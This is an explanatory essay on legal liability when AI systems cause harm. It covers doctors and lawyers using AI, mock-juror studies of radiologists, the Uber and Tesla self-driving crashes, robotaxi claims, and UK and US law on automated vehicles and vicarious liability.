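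In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that contracts should play a larger role in AI liability. He thinks businesses dealing with each other are usually best at dividing foreseeable risks between themselves. AI systems acting for the vendor and the customer could negotiate terms for each use, so a florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less. The contracts could provide for injured third parties, lawmakers could set minimum terms, and vendors would publish basic information about testing and reliability. In return, vendors would be shielded from tort claims. Customers would know in advance what they could recover, instead of relying on litigation, which Ball compares to a casino. He doesn't think the scheme would work for catastrophes, and he accepts that the near-term answer may be a compromise, such as protection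 from lawsuits for companies that follow agreed best practices.

The strongest objection comes from a reader's comment under the essay. The hard cases involve people who have no contract with the vendor, and the terms such a person would accept depend on what she could claim without a contract. If the law shields vendors from liability, the patient with the missed bleed has nothing to bargain with, and neither the hospital nor the vendor gains much by offering her generous terms. Lawmakers could require every contract to compensate people like her, which Ball's proposal allows. But they would then have to decide how much a vendor owes a stranger for a rare error, and whether it owes anything when nobody was careless.

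## Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who rely on AI

A doctor who uses AI usually remains responsible for the result, as does a solicitor who uses AI to prepare a court document. The patient with the missed bleed would therefore find it simpler to sue over the radiologist's reading than over the scan-reading software. Courts have long experience of judging doctors' work, but she could spend years arguing about whether the software is a product.

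### How courts judge professional work

Courts mostly let a profession set its own standard of care. In England and Wales, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what she did. This is the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case. The House of Lords later added, in *Bolitho*, that the opinion has to withstand logical analysis, so a judge can reject a common practice that is illogical. In the United States, doctors traditionally had to use the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, and each side's expert witnesses tell the jury what that is. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, and many states protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession. German judges usually appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

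The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce regards AI as another tool for professionals and sees no need for a separate rule about it. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce expects professionals to be able to explain to clients, in broad terms, how a system works. A professional who doesn't oversee the system's output "is likely to be found negligent".

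The radiologist's job was to read the scan, so the software's mistake helps her defense only if it would also have misled a competent colleague. That is harder to argue about a scan than about most other things, because the blood is still visible on the image and the patient's expert, knowing it is there, will find it much more easily than she did.

The law professor Sara Gerke and her team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU, who generally agreed that the final responsibility was theirs even when they used AI (Medical Economics, 2025). They didn't think AI was part of the standard of care yet, though many expected it to become so.

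NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an article by Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026. The regulator of British doctors has also received complaints about doctors misusing AI.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Most discussion of doctors' liability for AI starts from Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019). *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* considers an AI system that recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose may be standard or unusual, and right or wrong for her, and her doctor may follow or reject the recommendation, which makes eight scenarios. Whatever the AI recommends, the doctor would probably be liable only in the two scenarios where she departs from standard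 care and the patient is worse off as a result. The safest way for a doctor to use AI would therefore be to confirm what she already planned to do, as AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports. That wastes much of the AI's value, since it helps most when it correctly recommends something unusual.

The analysis extends to other professionals if "standard care" means what competent peers would do:

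| AI output | Professional | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | None, because it causes no harm |
| Wrong | Overrides it | None, because it causes no harm |
| Wrong | Follows it | Likely if competent peers would have noticed the error, or if the advice departed from accepted practice |
| Right | Overrides it | Traditionally unlikely if the professional kept to accepted practice, but the risk is probably growing |

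The missed bleed belongs in the third row. Accepted practice protects the radiologist less than it protects the cancer doctor, who can defend a dose by showing that other specialists would have chosen it. No school of radiology holds that a visible bleed should go unreported, so the radiologist has to argue that competent readers sometimes miss a bleed like this one, which is true but harder to convince a jury of.

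Experiments with members of the public suggest that Price and colleagues were too optimistic about the fourth row and too pessimistic about the third. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each person in a representative sample of American adults one of four versions of the chemotherapy story. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual one was 4,500 mg. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the AI was wrong if the doctor followed its advice and right if she rejected it. Participants rated how reasonable her decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

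Participants rated the doctor highest (5.77) when she followed the AI's advice to give the standard dose and lowest (3.87) when she rejected it. When the AI recommended five times the standard dose, they rated her slightly higher for following the advice (5.09) than for rejecting it and giving the standard dose (4.55). On the older analysis, rejecting that advice should have been the safe choice.

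Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely on them as experts. All three groups gave their lowest ratings to the doctor who rejected standard advice. No group clearly preferred a doctor who rejected unusual advice to one who followed it.

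Tacconelli and colleagues treat this as confirmation of the earlier result. The American pattern is the same but much weaker, with the gap between the public's highest and lowest ratings falling from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two studies recruited through different companies, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change. The doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from accepted practice, which would lower her rating even if nobody cared about the AI. The two studies are still fairly good evidence against the idea that jurors would punish a doctor merely for following unusual advice from an AI system that her hospital routinely uses.

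### Liability for not using AI

A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out three examples that the Taskforce gives for England and Wales: a radiologist who doesn't use a very effective tumour detector available at a reasonable cost, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review, and a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for searching a large volume of documents.

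In each case the court would ask whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used AI. At first this test will protect most professionals who don't. Under *Bolam*, a radiologist isn't negligent for working without the tool if a responsible body of radiologists does the same and has a logical reason for it. American doctors have similar protection if they belong to a respectable minority. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that doctors should have a duty to use a tool only if it performs better statistically, institutions have endorsed it, and doctors know enough about how it works to make an informed judgment about relying on it.

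For the Stockholm scans, adding one of the tools to the first reader could have prevented about as many misses as a specialist's second reading. A patient whose hospital relied on a single junior reader could therefore reasonably argue that it should have bought the tool. But a hospital that already pays for a prompt second reading could reply that it had a precaution about as good. Because junior radiologists don't buy software, either patient would be criticising the hospital's purchasing more than the radiologist's work.

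The patient would still have to show that the tool would have made a difference. An expert can test this for a scan, but Clyde & Co warn that it may be difficult where nobody can reproduce the answer the AI would have given, as might happen if the patient complains that a doctor should have consulted a chatbot.

### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

Once a hospital has the tool, the tool's output becomes evidence. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested the effect of that evidence in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults, of whom 652 read about a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed and 682 about one accused of missing a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the five versions of each story. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed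 it too, and participants either were or weren't told how often the AI is wrong. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff by saying the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
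| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI found the bleed, the radiologist lost the support of about one participant in six. When the AI also missed it, she gained little or no support over the version without AI, and the difference could easily be chance. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped her a great deal in the brain-bleed story but less in the cancer story. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is magic, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

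Jurors have good reason to care about the false alarms. If half of the AI's alarms are false, a radiologist has to overrule it often, and doing so once more isn't obviously careless. The 1% figure, like the Geneva software's one miss in forty scans, sounds better than it is because most scans contain no bleed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed and the software misses ten of them, or a fifth. It would leave more than 900 scans unflagged, and only about 1% of those would contain a bleed.

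Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026, after an earlier version titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleed much worse. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had also read it beforehand without the AI. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the result when no AI was involved.

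The patient in the two versions had the same scan, the same wrong report and the same injury. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by having radiologists read every scan before seeing the AI's result, though it would lose some of the time the software was supposed to save. The experiment didn't test whether reading scans this way finds more bleeds. Radiologists can protect themselves more easily by agreeing with every flag. Baird, quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, worries that they already have reason to do so, and that patients will face unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety as a result.

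Verdicts are hard to predict from any of these experiments. The participants read a short story alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and then argue with each other. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how opposing experts would change their results. The participants also always knew that the patient had been harmed, and they judged only the doctor, with no vendor or hospital to share the blame. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, though the verdict a jury would probably reach affects how much the patient is offered.

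The comparisons between versions are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, but a gap of 17 percentage points between individuals could be larger or smaller between juries. If 12 jurors leaned independently in the same proportions as Bernstein's participants, a majority would start on the patient's side in about 56% of trials without AI and about 92% of trials in which the AI had found the bleed. Good expert testimony could shrink that difference considerably.

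### Getting past the doctor to the vendor

American vendors of medical AI have two defences besides arguing that software isn't a product. The first is the *learned-intermediary rule*, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs. It lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor understands the risk and decides what to do about it. A vendor that told the hospital its software often misses thin bleeds along the falx could argue that it had met its duty to warn, even if the patient was never told.

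The rule covers only claims about inadequate warnings, so the patient can still argue that the vendor should have designed a better product. In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, the law professor Frank Pasquale warns against extending the rule further. If a surgical robot's maker advertises a feature that avoids tendons, and the feature fails, Pasquale thinks the surgeon shouldn't take all the blame. Warnings also have limited use, because a radiologist who knows that the tool misses a sixth of bleeds still can't tell which ones it has missed. English courts have no equivalent rule, but they can consider what a manufacturer told doctors when they decide whether a medical product was defective.

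The second defence is federal *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law, the source of most American tort law. A federal statute stops states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices, but how much this protects a vendor depends on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared because it was substantially equivalent to an older device. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred most state claims over a heart catheter that had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA examines evidence that a device is safe and effective.

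Nearly all medical AI takes the second route, and by 2024 only three AI devices had gone through premarket approval. Preemption therefore protects very few vendors. It is unsettled whether preemption protects a third group, new devices of low or moderate risk that have no older equivalent. Some software that advises doctors isn't legally a device, so the FDA doesn't review it and this statute doesn't protect its vendor. A vendor worried about patients' lawsuits would have a reason to seek premarket approval, the most demanding review, but it would be expensive, and the learned-intermediary rule and the doubts about software already protect vendors fairly well.

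### Tools that assist and tools that replace

The learned-intermediary rule makes sense only if a professional stands between the vendor and the patient. Pasquale would therefore have the law distinguish tools that assist a professional from tools that replace one. A prescribing system might warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly and leave the decision to her. If the warning is wrong, the patient could sue both the doctor and the vendor, but would have to prove that each was negligent. Another system might block the prescription. If the patient needed both drugs, Pasquale would make the vendor strictly liable, because the doctor could not overrule the system.

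Pasquale hopes that this would discourage vendors from replacing experts too early. Vendors sometimes accept such responsibility voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that diagnoses an eye disease caused by diabetes, carries malpractice insurance for the software and assumes liability for injuries the software causes. Accepting liability also signals to buyers that the product is good, since the promise would ruin a vendor whose product was bad.

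Utah has begun to let AI replace doctors in stages. In January 2026 the company Doctronic started using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% at random after that (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). In an April letter, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

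In October Utah went further and approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each prescription after the AI issues it. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

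Under Pasquale's distinction, the AI assists a doctor for the first 100 patients and replaces one from the 101st. The 100th patient would have to prove negligence but the 101st would not, even if both had the same rash and got the same prescription from the same software. Any line will treat some similar patients differently, but this one at least follows a real change in who could have stopped the mistake. The second stage is harder to classify, because a physician who reviews a prescription the next day might prevent only some of the harm.

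Strict liability would also need a definition of a mistake. Some patients react badly to a cream that any good dermatologist would have prescribed, and a human doctor wouldn't be liable for that. Pasquale writes of *preventable* harm that a person in the loop might have avoided, which suggests comparing the AI's decision with what a competent doctor would have done. The patient would then have to prove much of what she would in an ordinary malpractice case, but not why the software went wrong or that the vendor was careless.

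Utah hasn't adopted this scheme in its terms with Nolla. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for the company for 12 months but doesn't endorse its use of AI. Anyone the AI physically harms can still seek remedies under the remaining law. That clause doesn't create a new claim, so an injured patient would presumably have to show negligence or a defective product. The Doctronic pilot includes malpractice cover for the AI's decisions, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Such insurance doesn't determine what a patient has to prove, but it makes her more likely to be paid if she wins.

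The staged reviews can catch common errors but will probably miss rare ones. If physicians found no serious mistakes in Nolla's first 500 patients, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in 170. They would have about a 5% chance of seeing a mistake that harms one patient in 10,000. That evidence may be adequate for acne creams, but it would be a poor basis for letting AI start patients on blood thinners.

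### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers are the clearest examples of professionals penalized for AI errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by the decisions after their opponents couldn't find them. A federal judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. Penalties have since become heavier. In a California insurance dispute in 2025, two firms had to pay about $31,000 over a brief in which roughly nine of 27 citations were wrong. Some of the AI tools used for the brief were made for legal research. In Alabama the same year, a federal judge removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to their regulator, although only one of them had used ChatGPT.

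English judges take a similar view. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The High Court still referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face proceedings for contempt.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database had passed 500 cases worldwide by November 2025, when Charlotin was adding several a day. Even at two a day since then, the total would have passed 1,200 by late 2026. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, and the database can't include fabrications that nobody noticed.

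The vendors paid nothing in any of the cases described here. Courts impose these sanctions to enforce duties that lawyers and litigants, but not vendors, owe to the court. A firm could try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract, but the vendor would reply that the firm could have looked up each case in a few minutes. Under the Hand formula, that is a very small burden. Selbst's worry about users who can't recognise an error doesn't apply here, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists.

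Sanctions don't compensate the client, who has to sue the lawyer separately. The loss is usually financial, but English and American law allow negligence claims for pure economic loss in some situations, including this one, because the lawyer agreed to protect the client's interests. In England the client may recover for losing a real chance of winning, even if that chance was below 50%. The cancer patient in *Gregg v Scott* got nothing for a lost chance of survival, so an English client can be better protected against a lawyer's AI error than a patient is against a doctor's. In most American states, the client has to prove that the original case would have succeeded.

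The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has consulted on whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI in court documents, according to New Law Journal. A declaration might remind lawyers to check that the cases they cite exist. It would do less about an AI system that misdescribes a real case or overlooks a precedent that would have won the case. Those errors take a skilled lawyer hours to find, and a client may never learn of them.

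## Vehicles, robots and the people told to supervise them

A lawyer can check an AI system's citations before filing them, but a person supervising a self-driving car may have two seconds to notice that it is about to hit someone, after months without such an incident. The law generally expects the supervisor to notice, although psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events.

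### Watching for a rare failure

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, investigated why radar operators on wartime anti-submarine patrols missed signals. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened about 24 times an hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

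People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. If people supervised AI in the same way, cutting a system's failure rate from 10% to 1% would cut uncaught failures from 1.6% of cases to 0.3%, about a fivefold improvement instead of a tenfold one. Looking for tools in pictures isn't much like driving, so the numbers are only illustrative, but many AI systems fail far less than 1% of the time.

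A driver who is watching the road may still fail to intervene. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues put 76 people in a car that steered itself very reliably around a test track. After about half an hour, the car came to an obstacle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one of the drivers were looking at the obstacle but still hit it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

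In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to absorb the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height stalled the plane. Much of the later discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. The person blamed doesn't always pay for the damage, however.

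### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was alone behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded its record of her movements each time, so it didn't calculate that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited for a second because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. Uber had also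 disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, which her lawyers said she was only listening to. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for a poor safety culture and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely looked at the recordings of their drivers.

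Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. A county prosecutor announced a year later that there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and she spent almost three years facing that charge before pleading guilty to endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

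Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" and treats her streaming as an example of what an under-stimulated brain does. This is too generous to her, because Mackworth's volunteers missed signals while still watching the dial, whereas she had stopped watching the road. But Uber could have seen this from the cameras in the car, and it had removed the second person who might have noticed.

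Blaming Vasquez did not save Uber from paying. She was its employee, so Uber would have been liable for her carelessness even if its software had worked properly. She was the crumple zone under criminal law, where an employer can't take the punishment on an employee's behalf.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In Tesla's case, the supervisor was a customer, George McGee, who had bought a 2019 Model S with Autopilot. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes the crash in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The parties agreed on most of the facts.

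On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound a warning or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside it. She died, and he was badly hurt.

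McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later accepted that watching the road was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla had plenty of evidence that McGee was a poor supervisor. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, many of them less than ten minutes apart. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second. Tesla logged all this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the feature.

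According to Tesla's (2025) request for a new trial, the plaintiffs argued that the design was flawed in three ways. They said Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, checked whether their hands were on the wheel but didn't use a camera to check where they were looking, and designed emergency braking that responded only to objects in the car's lane. The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. According to Fortune (2025), Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial but let the jury consider the rest.

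Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that it had met or exceeded industry standards, and that McGee was the sole cause. The argument about causation has some force, because the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. But one of those experts, Mary Cummings, also thought that a remedy Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

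The argument about the strikeouts seems stronger than the argument about braking. Tesla could have suspended a driver after a dozen strikeouts using data it already had, but if Tesla is right, braking for a car parked off the road would have required better technology than any carmaker then sold. In a report on an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had also recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention, and Tesla did not respond.

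It also helped that the victims were bystanders, because a driver who ignores warnings has a much weaker claim than someone who never saw them. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

In August 2025 the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed about $43 million of that, since it had to pay only for its own share. McGee had settled separately. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Without the punitive damages, the verdict would have cost Tesla less than that settlement.

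### Tesla's appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief that Florida's attorney general filed with those of Alabama and Georgia on 9 July 2026. They want the court to find for Tesla or order a new trial. If it does neither, they want the punitive damages removed or limited to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which they say is the maximum under Florida law. They argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation.

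Business groups filed briefs on the same day. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, points out that the case went to trial only on strict liability, so the jury did not have to find that Tesla was careless. It argues that a company shouldn't be punished if it followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, and was less to blame than somebody else. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objects that the jury judged a 2019 car by later standards.

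Tesla also relies on a Florida state court's decision in *Tesla v. Banner*, about another fatal crash in 2019. That court ruled out punitive damages because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury, according to Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. A federal court applying Florida law has to take such a decision seriously, so the punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Using the figure of $42.3 million that Tesla gives for its share of the losses, the main possibilities are:

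| Outcome of the appeal ($ million) | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.3 | 200 | 242.3 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensatory | 42.3 | 126.9 | 169.2 |
| Punitive damages limited to the compensatory amount | 42.3 | 42.3 | 84.6 |
| No punitive damages | 42.3 | 0 | 42.3 |
| Judgment for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla also wants the court to reduce the total losses to $69 million, which would cut its own share to $23 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led one of the coalitions supporting Tesla.

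Tesla and its supporters say that liability will discourage carmakers from adding safety features. This could be true of liability for emergency braking that misses some obstacles, because a carmaker that offered no emergency braking might escape such a claim. The argument is weak against liability for ignoring strikeouts, which a carmaker could avoid by locking out drivers who repeatedly fail to watch the road.

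The trial also showed how much depends on data that the maker holds. Tesla says the court rejected an accusation that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, but Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for deliberate violations. Tesla had told the other side that some of the crash data didn't exist, but an independent researcher recovered it.

### When nobody is supposed to be watching

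Tesla could blame McGee because Autopilot is only a driver-assistance system. A company that runs driverless taxis has no driver to blame, though it can still blame other road users.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for self-driving vehicles. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anybody monitoring it. The safety principles used in that decision must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine this company or withdraw its authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information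 it was required to disclose.

The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, such as speeding or going through a red light, but is still responsible for other things, such as insurance. She must also take over when the car alerts her to do so, and loses her immunity if she hasn't by the end of a set transition period. This is a much easier job than McGee's, because the car has to alert her when she needs to start paying attention. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for the journey.

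Compensation depends on an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim without proof that anybody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was liable. The victim is therefore paid first, and any dispute about the software is between two companies that can afford experts.

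None of this would have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both of their cars needed a person to supervise them. Someone using a system like Autopilot in Britain is still legally the driver. But the 2024 Act makes it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to confuse people into thinking it can drive itself, which could affect names like "Autopilot". The Act is not yet fully in force. In 2025 the government said it expected to finish implementing it in the second half of 2027.

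American states have no comparable scheme for paying victims, so people injured by robotaxis have to use ordinary tort law. An early case suggested that this might be fairly simple. In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors in California after a test car run by its subsidiary Cruise knocked him down. He claimed only negligence, and his complaint treated the car itself as the careless driver. GM accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care, and the parties settled within months. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have since proposed making this duty the general rule. A court would compare the "computer driver" with a careful human driver, and the company would pay if the computer drove less carefully. The victim wouldn't have to identify a flaw in the design.

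The best-known robotaxi injury happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The human driver fled. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. The robotaxi had no safety driver like Vasquez, and prosecutors charged the company. Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

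Claims against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, seem to be rare for the distance its cars drive. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. They estimated that human drivers would have had about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. The gap is large, though two injury claims are too few for a precise rate and the comparison comes partly from Waymo. Most publicly known injury claims against robotaxi operators have settled or are still pending, so courts have had little chance to decide what standard a driverless car must meet.

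Traffic tickets are designed for cars with drivers. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator. California police could not easily ticket an empty car until July 2026, when a new law let them send a notice of the violation to its manufacturer. Robotaxi companies also employ people who advise cars remotely when the driving system needs help. One of these workers could end up in Vasquez's position if a car follows bad advice, even though, unlike Vasquez, they can't use the brakes.

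### What the employee risks

Vicarious liability is an employee's most important protection against civil claims. In England and Wales, courts ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee, or in a similar position, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the work. American courts ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job. If so, the employer is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised her perfectly. The employee is liable too, but claimants usually sue the employer because it has insurance.

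Vicarious liability doesn't cover an AI system's own failures, so replacing an employee with a machine can make a victim's claim harder to prove. If a warehouse's forklift driver carelessly runs over a visitor's foot, the warehouse pays. If an autonomous forklift runs over the visitor's foot instead, the visitor has to show that the warehouse, the vendor or someone else was careless, or that the forklift was defective.

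In England and Wales, non-delegable duties close part of this gap. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement gives as examples an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce considers an organisation with such a duty likely to be liable if AI causes the harm the duty required it to prevent, even if using the AI wasn't negligent.

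It's unclear how this fits with the older cases. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson that an outside contractor ran. The Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, so it would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent. Software can't be negligent in that sense, but a court could instead ask whether it did as well as a competent person would have. The patient with the missed bleed would then have a good claim if a competent radiologist would have seen the blood, and she wouldn't need to show that the hospital had chosen its software badly.

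The warehouse visitor would find this argument harder to use, and a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would find it harder still. *Woodland* concerned people who were vulnerable or dependent on the defendant and already had a relationship with it, such as pupils and patients. A pedestrian normally has no such relationship with the robot's owner.

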